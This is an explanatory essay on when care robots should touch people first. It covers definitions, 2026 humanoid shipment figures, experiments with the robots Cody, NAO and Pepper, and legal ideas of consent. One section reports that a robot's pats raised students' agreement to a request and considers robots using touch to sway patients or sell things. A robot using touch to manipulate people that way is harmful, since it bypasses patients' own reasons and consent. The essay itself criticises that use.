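# When a Social Robot Should Initiate Touch

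## What it means for a robot to touch first

Social robots are machines that talk with people, care for them or keep them company. Some have arms and hands and can touch the people they serve. For example, a care robot might be standing beside a hospital bed with its hand just above a patient's forearm. A nurse has told it to wash the arm. The patient is awake and has glanced at the hand, but has neither spoken nor moved. Washing the arm is technically feasible, since a robotic nurse named Cody has wiped people's forearms in a laboratory, but it is unclear what the robot should do in the next second or two.

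The robot could touch the patient by lowering its hand and starting to wipe the arm. It could ask whether the patient would like the arm washed, and wait for an answer. It could offer by holding out its hand and letting the patient make contact. Or it could hold back, and perhaps call the nurse. The robot "decides" among these only in the sense that its software selects one based on what its sensors register.

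None of the four is safe in every case. Asking takes time, and a patient with dementia or poor hearing may not follow the question. A robot that asked again before every stroke of the cloth would soon become hard to bear. Offering works much better for holding hands than for washing a back. Holding back leaves the arm dirty. If the patient is sliding off the mattress, asking has the same result as holding back, because the answer will arrive too late.

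### Who starts the contact, and what it is for

Researchers in human-robot interaction classify touch by who starts it. In robot-initiated touch, the robot moves its body against a person who is mainly passive. In human-initiated touch, the person reaches for the robot, as when someone strokes Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal. In cooperatively initiated touch, it is unclear which of the two began the contact, usually because both were moving.

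Offered touch fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The robot holds out a hand or arm and waits for the person to complete the contact. Under the definitions, this is strictly human-initiated touch, even though the robot opened the exchange. It deserves its own name because a patient can avoid the contact by doing nothing, which is not possible when the robot lowers its hand onto them.

Research on nursing draws a separate distinction, based on the purpose of the touch. Instrumental touch is contact that a task requires, such as cleaning skin, dressing a wound or steadying someone on the way to a chair. Affective touch is meant to comfort, greet or show warmth, and no task requires it. A rough test is whether the task would fail without the contact. A nurse has to touch a patient's arm to wash it, but can explain a prescription without patting the patient's hand.

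A patient cannot tell from the movement alone whether a touch is instrumental or meant to comfort. A carer who moves a hand slowly along a patient's forearm may be cleaning it or soothing the patient, who has to work out which from the cloth, the words and the setting. Some touches do both, as when a carer holds a patient's hand still for an injection and the patient finds the grip reassuring. An instrumental touch can also be unwelcome, as when a patient does not want to be washed.

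The remaining distinction is between intended contact and collision. A robot's contact with a person can be called intended if it was part of the planned action that the software selected. Unplanned contact is a collision. The table classifies some familiar cases.

| Case | Who starts the contact | Purpose | Intended or collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | Usually both | Affective (greeting) | Intended |
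| Hug | Robot, person or both | Affective | Intended |
| Bed bath | Robot | Instrumental | Intended |
| Tap on the shoulder | Robot | To get attention | Intended |
| Accidental bump | Whichever was moving | None | Collision |

Several of these entries depend on how the contact happens. A handshake is cooperative only if both arms move. A robot that takes hold of a hand hanging at someone's side has initiated the touch, even if the result looks like a handshake. A robot that opens its arms and waits is offering a hug. It touches first if it closes them around a person who is standing stiffly. Even when a person starts the hug, they may want to leave it before the robot lets go, and from then on the contact continues because of the robot.

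The tap on the shoulder is harder to classify. The task does not require it if the patient can hear, because the robot could speak instead, but probably does if the patient is deaf and facing the other way. Whether a touch is instrumental can therefore depend on the person who receives it, so a designer cannot rely on a fixed list of instrumental touches.

A robot that accidentally backs into a visitor literally meets the definition of robot-initiated touch, because it has moved its body against a passive person. It seems better to reserve the term for intended contact, though some cases are mixed. A robot may aim for the forearm and touch the elbow instead, in which case it intended a touch but not that one. The visitor also doesn't know what the robot planned and may mistake an accidental bump for a shove.

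When a robot with a face, a voice and arms touches people, they are likely to ask what the touch means, because they readily attribute purposes to things that look and move like themselves. They rarely wonder about intent when an automatic blood-pressure cuff squeezes the arm, a massage chair kneads the back or the restraining bar of a fairground ride presses on the lap. These simpler machines make motions that someone fixed in advance.

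### The parts of the robot that produce a touch

All of the robot's information about the patient comes from its sensors. Cameras show the patient's face, posture and arm, microphones pick up speech, and force sensors in the robot's wrist or fingertips measure how hard its hand is pressing. None of these sensors measures whether the patient is willing to be touched. If a camera records the patient drawing the arm back a few centimetres, the software has to infer whether the patient was objecting, had an itch or was trying to make room.

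A policy is a mapping from what a robot senses to what it does. Engineers train a learned policy on data or rewards instead of writing it by hand. The data might be many recordings of people steering the robot through a task. A reward is a score, and training adjusts the policy so that its actions score higher. Many humanoids (robots with roughly human arms and trunk) now run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output movements. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) describes newer designs that add a world model, which predicts how a scene will change over a long task.

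Any tendency this sort of policy has to touch a patient, ask or wait is spread across a very large set of trained numbers. No line of code specifies when to touch, so nobody can simply look the tendency up.

The controller carries out the movement the policy selects, such as "lower the hand onto the forearm". It calculates the motor commands many times a second and corrects them as the arm moves. To limit force, it can lower the hand until the wrist sensor registers light resistance, hold the pressure within a narrow band while the cloth moves, and pull away if the force climbs too high. Designers often add springs in the joints, or software that imitates springs, so that the arm gives way when someone pushes against it, a property roboticists call compliance.

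Separating the parts helps because they fail in different ways. A camera may miss a flinch. A policy may select "touch" when the sensor data clearly favored asking first. A controller may press too hard on the arm of someone who was happy to have it washed. Better force control fixes only the last of these failures, so a robot that has it can still touch someone, however gently, who did not want to be touched.

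### Where such robots stand in late 2026

Humanoids are now a real product, though few seem to work at bedsides. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public spaces, where strangers, including children, come within reach of a robot's arms.

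杨 reports Counterpoint's breakdown by use of some 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. Entertainment, research, education and data collection together made up more than 60%. Guiding visitors and helping shoppers accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. All other uses made up roughly 3% at most, and the breakdown gives no separate figure for care.

Chinese officials evidently expect this to change. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes humanoids as spreading quickly into home companionship, elder care, child care and public services, and China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory standard under which users would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact. The manufacturer UBTech has also launched a consumer brand, UWORLD, for companionship, education and entertainment in the home. These accounts and the shipment figures can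 both be right if care is growing from a very small base, as the figures suggest.

All such counts need some caution. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that credits China alone with more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. That is almost twice Counterpoint's worldwide total, so the two are almost certainly counting different things. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). It counts only machines taller than 140 cm bought for commercial and professional work other than research and entertainment. Counterpoint, which uses a broader definition, forecasts more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, a rise of 210%, which implies about 16,000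 in 2025.

Products that touch people by design matter more here. Surgical robots are the clearest case. Suppliers sold 8,400 of them in 2025, 57% more than the year before, according to the same federation. But a surgeon directs the instruments, and the patient has normally agreed to the operation beforehand and is often under anaesthetic during it. The robot therefore doesn't have to judge from moment to moment whether the patient wants to be touched. Massage chair users also consent beforehand, by sitting down and pressing a button.

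At the other end are robots designed to keep away from people. In September 2026, Agility Robotics, an American company with machines at work for Amazon and Toyota, unveiled a humanoid called Digit 5. Its sensors continuously scan for people, and when they detect someone, the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Keeping the robot clear of bystanders makes sense because it can repeatedly lift 50 pounds.

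Cooperative safety is new for humanoid robots. Before Digit 5 appeared, Agility's Wise told Tech Briefs that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". Wise contrasted this with collaborative safety, which concerns a person and a robot that can touch the same workpiece at the same time. Wise also argued that the industry would be stuck until humanoids could leave their enclosed work cells. The aim is for robots and people to share a floor without harm, which a robot can do without ever touching anyone on purpose.

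The home robot NEO, made by 1X, falls somewhere in between. Fortune (2025) described it as a soft-bodied, slow-moving machine that can carry about 55 pounds and sometimes falls over. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that its hands have tactile sensing and force control, the abilities that a gentle touch on a person would require. But 1X sells NEO for household chores, and Vargas finds that it still lacks the reliable autonomy to do them.

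For now, people often control humanoid robots remotely. NEO is on sale for $20,000 but works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The robotics federation also notes that current uses of humanoids often require remote operation. This complicates the idea of a robot touching first. If an operator in another building moves NEO's hand onto its owner's shoulder, the robot makes the contact, but a person has chosen it based on what the cameras show. The owner may be unable to tell whether the robot or an operator chose the touch.

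Products designed to touch people let a person choose the moment, while humanoids that can move about freely either keep their distance or often have a person at the controls. Robots that decide for themselves when to touch someone who is awake are found mostly in research, where engineers have built systems for facial massage, skin care, hygiene and moving patients. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, with recent work stressing collision avoidance. Social and ethical questions received less attention. Engineers therefore have more research to draw on for keeping a robot clear of people than for getting it to judge whether someone would like a hand on the arm.

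### Why the decision is hard

The patient in the bed has still said nothing. The silence might mean consent, or the patient might be half asleep, not have heard, not understand what the robot is for, or object but feel too awkward to say so. Patients' movements can be just as ambiguous. Someone who turns a forearm upwards may be presenting it for washing or reaching for a glass of water, and a shoulder may stiffen from fear, from pain or because the room is cold. The nurse's instruction establishes that the arm needs washing, but not whether the patient is willing.

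Patients also differ in how they respond to touch. A pat on the hand may comfort one patient and seem presumptuous to another, so a robot that does what suits the average patient could easily be wrong about both. The same patient's response can also change during the day or depend on who is touching them. Someone who enjoyed company in the morning may want nobody near after bad news in the afternoon, or may accept from a familiar nurse a touch that would be unwelcome from a machine.

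Since the robot cannot be certain who wants to be touched, it will sometimes touch people who do not want it and hold back from people who do. An unwanted touch usually does more harm than a missed one, so it is better to ask or offer when the signs are unclear. This hardly applies when a patient is already halfway out of bed and may fall.

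## What being touched by a robot does to people

When a robot holds back from touching a patient, the loss depends on what the touch would have done. An unwashed arm stays dirty whatever the patient thinks of robots. A pat on the hand doesn't clean or steady the patient, so any benefit has to come from how the patient responds. They might feel calmer, talk more freely, or get on with an exercise they had been putting off. Either kind of touch can also frighten or annoy someone.

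Caris-Verhallen and colleagues observed 165 interactions between nurses and patients and saw instrumental touch in 78% of them and affective touch in 42%. A robot that copied nurses would therefore touch people to comfort them fairly often, which raises the question of whether people want that from a machine.

### Cleaning and comforting with the same movement

Human nurses probably move differently when they wash an arm than when they stroke it, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a touch's purpose. A robot can repeat one movement almost exactly, so researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology used Cody, the robotic nurse that wipes forearms. They had students, most of them engineers, lie on a bed in a mock hospital room and rest their right arm between strips of tape. The researchers told them that Cody would mimic nursing duties by gesturing, but not that it would touch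 anyone. After a couple of quiet minutes, Cody reached over and lowered a flat, towel-covered hand onto the forearm. Pressing lightly, it slid the hand about 14 cm one way and back, then withdrew. The reach, the wipe and the withdrawal took about seven seconds each.

Only Cody's speech varied. It told half of the 56 participants that it was cleaning them and told the other half, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Within each half, Cody spoke to 14 people before touching them and to 14 afterwards. This 2×2 design crosses two purposes with two timings so that the effect of each can be estimated separately. The researchers recruited 63 people but excluded six who misunderstood what Cody was doing and one whose questionnaire data was affected by a software fault.

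The purpose of the touch made a large difference. In a questionnaire, ten of the 28 people in the comfort groups agreed that they would rather Cody had left their arm alone, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the cleaning touch as slightly necessary (4.8 on average) and the comforting touch as slightly unnecessary (2.9). Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Cleaning also had the better result on the other seven measures. For example, people in the cleaning groups felt less aroused (less alert or agitated), enjoyed the touch more and were more willing to repeat it, but these three differences were not significant after the correction.

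The touch needed a purpose that people recognized and accepted, but it did not have to be useful, since nobody's arm needed washing. Half of the participants learned the purpose only after the touch had ended. The study found no significant interaction between purpose and timing, so an explanation may change how people feel about a touch they have already had, although 14 people per group is too few to be confident about this.

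For the robot at the bedside, this means that two touches with the same force, speed and location can get quite different receptions.

The result doesn't establish that people dislike comfort from robots in general. Ten of the 28 people in the comfort groups agreed that they would have preferred no touch. Cody is also a large, metallic, headless machine, and it leaned over people who were lying down. One participant could imagine a robot "performing tasks, not necessarily providing emotional support", which may be a common view. Valori, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, showed 152 people comics in which one character touched another who was sad. Readers judged the touch less appropriate when one of the pair was a robot, but the gap was smaller among readers more inclined to trust technology. The readers were judging drawings, though,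 and might feel differently about a hand on their own arm.

The Georgia researchers then had Cody repeat the routine. All 56 participants allowed it, but in every group they reported feeling less happy than after the first trial. The researchers attributed this to the session, which lasted about 45 minutes and involved a lot of waiting and form-filling. That is plausible, but no comparison group sat through the same session without a second touch, so the drop could reflect either boredom or a growing dislike of the contact. The difference matters for a robot that would wash the same person every morning, since novelty wears off quickly.

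### Whether a spoken warning helps

The researchers had expected people to prefer a warning, but the differences on nine of the 11 measures they checked were in the opposite direction. People who heard Cody speak first were more aroused, reported a less positive mood and were more inclined to wish that it had not touched them. Only the difference in arousal remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

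A later experiment with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a face, found the opposite. *Gaze-Height and Speech-Timing Effects on Feeling Robot-Initiated Touches* (Shiomi, Hirano and colleagues, 2020) reports that people preferred Pepper to speak before touching them rather than after, and that changing the height of its gaze made no significant difference. *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) describes the setting as a hospital scene similar to Cody's, and adds that participants felt safer and more comfortable, and liked Pepper more, when it announced the contact.

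The most likely explanation for the clash is that Cody's voice startled people. The robot had stood silent for minutes before it spoke. Three participants who had heard the warning said the voice startled them, and one called it "thundering". Of the 21 people who wanted Cody's voice changed, 13 were in the warning groups.

Skin conductance rises when an aroused person sweats, and usable recordings from 40 participants fit this account. Cody's first action raised skin conductance by a similar amount whether it spoke or moved its arm, and both actions had much less effect when they came later. Contact raised it in every group. These results also suggest that "no warning" is a slightly misleading label, because even people who heard nothing could watch the arm approach for seven seconds.

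The wording of the warnings is another problem. In the cleaning groups, Cody said that it was going to rub the participant's arm. In the comfort groups, it said only that everything would be all right and that the doctor was coming. Half of the people the researchers counted as warned therefore heard nothing about touch before the robot reached for their arm. Some of them may well have found the reassurance more alarming than silence.

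Other differences may have contributed. People probably expect a robot with a face to talk, and seven of Cody's participants asked for it to have a head or face. The two teams also worked in different countries. There are too few experiments to tell how much each factor matters.

Both experiments compared speaking before the touch with speaking after it, so neither provides much evidence about a robot that never speaks. Fifteen of Cody's participants said they would have liked some warning, and 11 of those 15 had not heard one. People also seem to like speech during a touch. According to The Psychologist, Sawabe and colleagues had a robotic arm stroke the backs of 31 volunteers, and the stroking worked better when a synthesized voice made small talk at the same time. Cody's result is therefore a better argument for letting patients hear the robot before the warning than for building a silent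 robot.

### Pats from a small robot

Hoffmann and Krämer studied how people react when a robot touches them without warning and not as part of a task. They used NAO, a plastic humanoid about 57 cm tall, as a student counselor. A hidden operator triggered each scripted line and movement. With half of the 48 students in the analysis, NAO leaned forward at four points in the conversation and patted the back of their left hand three times. With the other half, it made the same gesture with its arm held higher, so that it missed the hand.

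Nobody pulled away or told the robot to stop. Students smiled or laughed at 55 of the 96 touches, compared with 26 of the 96 matching moments in the other group. Some of the laughter may have come from surprise. One student recalled feeling terrified at first and thinking the robot had broken, before realizing the pat was deliberate.

The students who received pats also reported feeling better during the conversation and less negative afterwards. But Hoffmann and Krämer used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither result would have reached the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test. The pats made no significant difference to how students rated the robot, the conversation or their closeness to the robot.

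The most striking result was that students agreed to a request more often when NAO had patted their hand. During the third pat, NAO mentioned a course in Business English and asked whether they were interested. Seventeen of 21 students said yes (81%), compared with 10 of 21 who had received no pats (48%). The paper reports 63% and 37%, but those figures are each group's share of the 27 students who said yes. The 81% and 48% rates exclude three students in each group who gave unclear answers. If those students count as not agreeing, the rates become 71% and 42%.

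The gap is still only seven people, and saying yes didn't commit anyone to anything. Afterwards, the experimenter pretended to drop a pile of papers, and 13 of 23 students in the touch group helped pick them up, compared with 9 of 23 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment used a cover story that kept the students' hands in place, which limits what the experiment can show about a robot at a bedside. The researchers told the students that a box in front of the robot was measuring their skin conductance and asked them to rest a hand on it. The box was a shoebox full of books with a cable attached. A student who pulled away would have believed they were spoiling the measurement. Hoffmann and Krämer acknowledge that this may have restricted people's reactions, so the fact that nobody pulled away is only weak evidence that nobody wanted to.

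Forty-nine students took part, but the analysis covers only 48. The researchers excluded one of the 25 students the robot patted, because she was strongly touch-avoidant and her answers were far from the average. She had a more negative attitude to robots beforehand and gave a more negative evaluation afterwards. Removing an outlier is defensible when the aim is to estimate a typical reaction from a small sample. But data on people like her are more useful than data on the typical student for designing a robot that has to decide whom to touch.

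Several differences may explain why people responded better to these pats than to Cody's attempt at comfort. NAO is small and toylike, and the students were sitting up and already talking with it. They also seem to have found a purpose for the contact. Some thought the robot was trying to calm them or form a bond, and others thought it was emphasizing its words. On average they rated the touch as functional, although the researchers had designed it not to be. This fits the Cody result, since in both cases people responded to the purpose they saw in the touch.

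Hoffmann (2017), in *That Robot Touch that Means so Much*, concludes from four studies that how desirable people find a robot's touch depends on the robot's shape and size, their own attitudes to robots and touch, the intimacy of the contact, and who touches whom.

### How much good a brief touch does

Other experiments with NAO have been less encouraging. In 2017, Willemse and colleagues had the robot speak soothingly to 39 people while they watched frightening films. It also placed a hand on the shoulder of about half of them. The touch had no detectable effect on their bodies, their mood or their willingness to donate money. The team suspected this was because NAO's hand was hard and at room temperature.

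Willemse and van Erp (2018) tried a similar setup with 67 people, some of whom first had a conversation meant to build a bond with the robot. This time the touch seemed to help. Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, report that it lowered heart rate and raised ratings of intimacy, while the bonding conversation made no further difference. They found no description of a warmer or more human-like touch in the second experiment, so the cold hand probably doesn't fully explain the earlier failure. Everyone in the second experiment had already seen how the robot looked and moved, which may have helped. With samples this small, the two results could also differ by chance.

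A 2026 experiment is similarly inconclusive. Nandi (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression*, describes how 30 people discussed their worries for 20 minutes with RoBoHoN, a small humanoid that is also a phone. The robot gently stroked the hands of 16 of them with velvet as they talked. *Scientific Reports* has accepted the underlying paper, *The impact of affective touch from robots on mood states*, and released it before final editing. Negative mood fell within the touch group, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Only the comparison between groups tests the effect of touch, because people may well feel better after talking about their worries anyway. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

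Studies of touch in general find much clearer benefits. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of … touch interventions* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered medium-sized. The overall effect in adults was 0.52, with larger benefits for pain (0.69), anxiety felt at the time (0.64) and depression (0.59).

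Touch from objects and robots improved physical health about as much as touch from people (effect sizes of 0.56 and 0.51), but improved mental health less (0.34 and 0.58). Unfamiliarity alone probably does not explain the smaller mental health benefit, because adults benefited about equally from touch by someone they knew and by a health professional.

The 0.34 figure is not a good estimate of the benefit of a pat from a care robot. The analysis pools robots with other objects, so it gives no separate figure for robots. Most of the adult studies tested massage, and the typical course was four 20-minute sessions. Very few sessions lasted less than five minutes, whereas Cody's wipe lasted seven seconds. Packheiser and colleagues also found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect. In addition, participants always know whether they are being touched, which may influence what they report.

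They also note that touch has to feel pleasant to do people good, and that their analysis could not account for this. The pooled benefits therefore can't justify touching a patient whose feelings about it are unknown. On the present evidence, a brief affective touch from a robot probably does a little good for some people. If so, the patient usually loses very little when a robot leaves out a doubtful pat.

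### Whether a good response justifies the touch

Even so, one might argue that a robot should go ahead. Most people in these experiments reacted well, few complained, and asking permission for a pat can make it awkward. Human nurses don't ask before every reassuring touch. People also don't always know what they will enjoy. One of Cody's participants was surprised to feel calmer afterwards.

In the Cody experiment, 11 of the 56 participants said they would have preferred the robot not to touch them. When the researchers asked them to lie down again, all 11 let it touch them a second time. An observer who judged only by their behavior would have concluded that everyone was content. These were healthy students who could have left the laboratory. A patient who relies on the robot for washing and meals has more reason to put up with unwanted touch.

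People can also react to the same touch in opposite ways, which an average can hide. Bickmore and colleagues gave a virtual character a device that squeezed the user's hand to convey empathy. When it did, users who were receptive to human touch tended to report a better working relationship with the character, while those who were not tended to report a worse one. Both trends were only marginally significant, but the pattern is what one would expect.

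A patient's response comes after the contact, so it can't give the robot the right to make that contact. It can help the robot decide whether to touch the same patient again in similar circumstances. Even then, a patient may enjoy a pat and still object that they didn't consent to it.

### Touch as persuasion

The argument gets weaker still when "responding well" means doing what the robot asks. Psychologists have known for decades that touch can make people more compliant. In one study that Hoffmann and Krämer describe, waitresses who briefly touched customers while returning their change received larger tips. Other researchers have found that touch makes people shop longer and drink more alcohol.

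Robots seem able to do something similar. In *Does a Robot's Touch Encourage Human Effort?*, Shiomi, Nakagawa and colleagues found that participants kept at a dull computer task for significantly longer when a small robot stroked their hand. The participants had first taken hold of the robot's other hand at its request, so they had some part in starting the contact, unlike the students in the NAO experiment.

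Touch may also affect what people disclose and how they respond to criticism or unfairness. Howcroft and colleagues describe an experiment in China in which Pepper laid its hand on the hands of people who were talking about stress. They became more willing to disclose personal matters, but only when Pepper spoke in a human-like voice. In an online study, 332 people watched videos of a research robot helping someone at work, and judged its criticism fairer when it also patted the person on the back. In a bargaining game that Hoffmann and Krämer cite, a robot's touch on the arm dampened the brain's response to unfair offers but did not change how people played.

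The influence of a robot's touch may be benign. Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that robots could use touch to encourage people to exercise or take their medication. For example, a patient recovering from a hip operation might want to walk again but tend to give up after a few steps. The robot's hand on their shoulder might help them keep going. The robot would be helping the patient do something they had already decided to do, much as a physiotherapist would, and objecting to that seems fussy.

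The same experiment also has a less benign reading. The pats gave the students no new information about the Business English course, and the students who received them did not rate the robot more highly or feel closer to it. Hoffmann and Krämer think the touch worked on a subconscious, emotional level. If they are right, the pats changed people's answers without giving them a reason to change their minds, which is close to what most people mean by manipulation. A robot could use the same pat to sell a subscription, or to get a frail patient to agree to something that mainly suits the staff.

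Both readings are reasonable, and which one applies depends largely on whose goal the touch serves and whether the patient knows about it. A practical test is to tell the patient in advance that the robot may put a hand on their shoulder to encourage them to continue, and ask whether they still want it to. Many people in rehabilitation would probably agree, but far fewer would if the robot were trying to sell them something. Telling people may weaken the effect, but if a touch works only on people who don't know what it is for, that is a good reason not to use it.

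It is also unclear how strong the effect is. The touch did not increase donations in either of the experiments by Willemse and colleagues, so a pat may sway people only when agreeing costs them little or nothing.

A robot's touch can influence whether people give it permission to touch them. Suppose a robot pats a patient's hand while asking whether it may wash their arm, and the pat raises agreement from 48% to 81%, as in the NAO experiment. About two in five of the patients who agreed would then have done so because of the pat. A robot should therefore avoid touching patients while it asks for their permission.

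## What counts as consent to a robot's touch

A robot's designers have to decide what counts as a patient's permission before the robot can act on it. Consent here means the patient's willingness to be touched. A consent signal, such as a nod, a held-out arm or the word "yes", is only evidence of that willingness. A patient may say yes without wanting to be touched, or may be happy to have an arm washed and give no sign of it.

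In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argue that roboticists should borrow the distinctions lawyers draw about consent. They start from the law of intentional torts, which lets people sue those who deliberately wrong them. They use this law as a guide to good behavior, even in situations too minor for court, and do not suggest that robots should become legal persons.

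### Battery and everyday contact

Battery is the tort that matters most for touch. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person can be liable for battery if they intend a harmful or offensive contact with someone and that contact occurs. A contact is offensive if it "offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity", so it need not hurt or leave a mark. If a robot kept washing a patient who had told it to stop, the contact would very likely be offensive in this sense, even if it was gentle.

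English law doesn't treat ordinary contact as battery, because people can't move through crowded places without touching each other. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), a police officer took hold of a woman's arm to stop her walking away, without arresting her. The court held that this was a battery. Robert Goff's judgment excepted contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life", such as jostling in a busy street or a touch to get someone's attention, but held that restraining the woman went beyond that.

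The same exception may not cover a robot that taps a visitor's shoulder, because the exception depends on custom and people have had very little time to form customs about robots. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether people expect robots to be more careful about consent than humans are, and leave the question open. Washing falls outside the exception in any case, since strangers don't ordinarily wash each other.

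It is also unclear whom a patient could sue. Battery requires intent, and a court is unlikely to find any in a robot. The patient would have to show that a person, perhaps a remote operator or whoever set the robot to work, intended the contact. Otherwise the patient would have to claim for negligence or a defective product, even though the objection to the touch is the same.

### The kinds of consent

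Sarathy and colleagues distinguish five kinds of consent and divide the first, actual consent, into express and inferred. Many of their examples take place in restaurants, so the table applies their definitions to robots.

| Kind | Definition | Robot example | Could it license the touch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | The person is willing and puts it into words | A patient tells the robot, "Yes, wash my arm" | Yes, within the limits of what they agreed to |
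| Actual, inferred | The person is willing and their conduct shows it | A patient rolls up a sleeve and lays the arm on the robot's towel | Yes, if the conduct clearly refers to this touch |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but someone could reasonably think they were | A patient who hates touch holds out an arm because nurses usually expect it | It may excuse the touch afterwards |
| Presumed | The person has not consented, but would if asked | A robot catches a patient who is falling | Yes in an emergency, rarely otherwise |
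| Constructive | The person objects, but a reasonable person would agree | A robot steers a protesting visitor away from a smoke-filled stairwell | Not without a human decision |
| Reluctant | The person goes along with it unhappily | A patient says "if you must" and looks at the wall | Perhaps in law, but the robot should offer an alternative |

Actual consent can be very indirect. In one example, a head waiter walks up to a guest and says, "May I?" The guest extends both arms and the waiter takes off the guest's coat, although neither has mentioned it. If the waiter had then searched the guest, as airport security might, the extended arms would not have counted as consent. A robot that picks up a cloth and says "Shall we?" leaves the patient to guess what comes next. It would be better for the robot to say that it is going to wash the patient's arm.

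A robot's sensors cannot distinguish inferred consent from apparent consent. Two patients may hold out an arm in the same way, one willing and the other not, so no rule can limit the robot to touching willing patients. The distinction matters more after the touch. For Sarathy and colleagues, apparent consent permits an act that is still morally wrong, so the staff owe the unwilling patient an apology and should correct the robot's records. The distinction also matters to designers, because a company that knows its robot will misread one outstretched arm in 20 has accepted those unwanted touches in advance, whereas a nurse who misreads one has made an honest mistake.

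Someone who knows that a person objects to touch cannot use apparent consent as a defense. Applying this rule to robots requires deciding what counts as knowing. If a nurse has written in a patient's file that the patient hates being touched and a robot touches them anyway, the hospital can hardly defend itself by saying that the robot's software never opened the file.

Constructive consent is the most troubling kind because it overrides an explicit refusal. Sarathy and colleagues call the doctrine rare and controversial, and give the example of a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Any justification probably depends heavily on the officer's public role and the driver's ability to complain later. A robot has no such role, so it should leave these decisions to people.

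Reluctant consent may satisfy the law even when something is still wrong. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a taxi driver who takes a route through a district that the passenger associates with a past trauma. The passenger says nothing but looks away from the windows. They suggest that the driver should notice this and try another route. Similarly, a robot can hand a reluctant patient the cloth or call a nurse.

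### What a yes covers

Permission for one touch does not extend to every similar one. In *Mohr v Williams*, a 1905 Minnesota case, a patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. The court held that he needed her consent for the left ear too. By the same reasoning, a patient who lets a robot wash their forearm hasn't agreed to have their face washed.

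Permission also depends on who is touching and why. Someone who agrees to let a nurse wash them has not agreed to let a robot do it, and agreeing to the robot may not cover a stranger operating it from another building. People reacted so differently to Cody's wipe when the robot presented it as comfort rather than cleaning that permission to clean an arm shouldn't count as permission to stroke it.

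*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes storing such limits in a form software can check. The record is *C* = ⟨*H*, *A*, *S*, *T*, *E*, *P*⟩, where *H* is the person who consents, *A* the permitted actions, *S* the permitted places, including body regions, and *T* the period. *E* lists exclusions, and *P* states whether one robot may pass the permission to another. By default, it may not. For the patient in the hospital bed, the record might permit wiping with a damp cloth, on the hands and forearms, between 8:00 and 8:30 this morning, but not near the drip in the left wrist. The record has no entry for purpose. A designer should add one, since "wiping with a damp cloth" could describe either cleaning or soothing.

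Haklidir's main concern is that permission becomes distorted as robots hand tasks to one another. Suppose a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse, which passes the medication to a pharmacy robot, which passes it to a robot at the bedside. Three hours later, the bedside robot is about to give the patient a pill. Haklidir scores the risk that the original permission no longer fits by combining four quantities, each between 0 and 1. They are how irreversible the action is (0.6), how much of an eight-hour validity period has passed (0.375), how long the chain of robots is (0.6) and how vague the permission was (0.3). Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others a weight of 0.2, so the weighted sum is:

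Γ = 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

The threshold in the example is 0.45, so the robot has to ask again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead. The weights and the threshold are illustrative, and Haklidir acknowledges that real ones would need empirical work.

A robot can use a score like this to decide whether to ask again, but should not use it to handle a refusal. In the example, elapsed time can add at most 0.2, so it would not trigger a new question by itself, even at the end of the permission's validity period. A patient who says "stop" has ended the permission whatever the other terms add up to, so the refusal belongs among the exclusions, where it blocks the action outright.

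People can attach conditions to their consent and withdraw it at any time. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish several replies that a robot could easily confuse. "Not yet" postpones the decision, so the robot may ask again later. "No" refuses the touch or, if the robot has already started washing the patient, withdraws permission to continue. "Only if the water is warm" makes the permission conditional, and cold water cancels it. A robot that treated "no" as "not yet" would keep asking until the patient gave in.

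Withdrawn consent is easy to respect when the robot can just lift the cloth. It is harder when the robot is supporting a patient halfway to a chair, because letting go at once could cause a fall. The robot should then lower the patient onto the nearest safe surface and release them, saying what it is doing so that they don't think it has ignored them. In most other cases, stopping by mistake wastes only a few seconds, so it makes sense to require clear consent before starting and to stop at the first sign of an objection.

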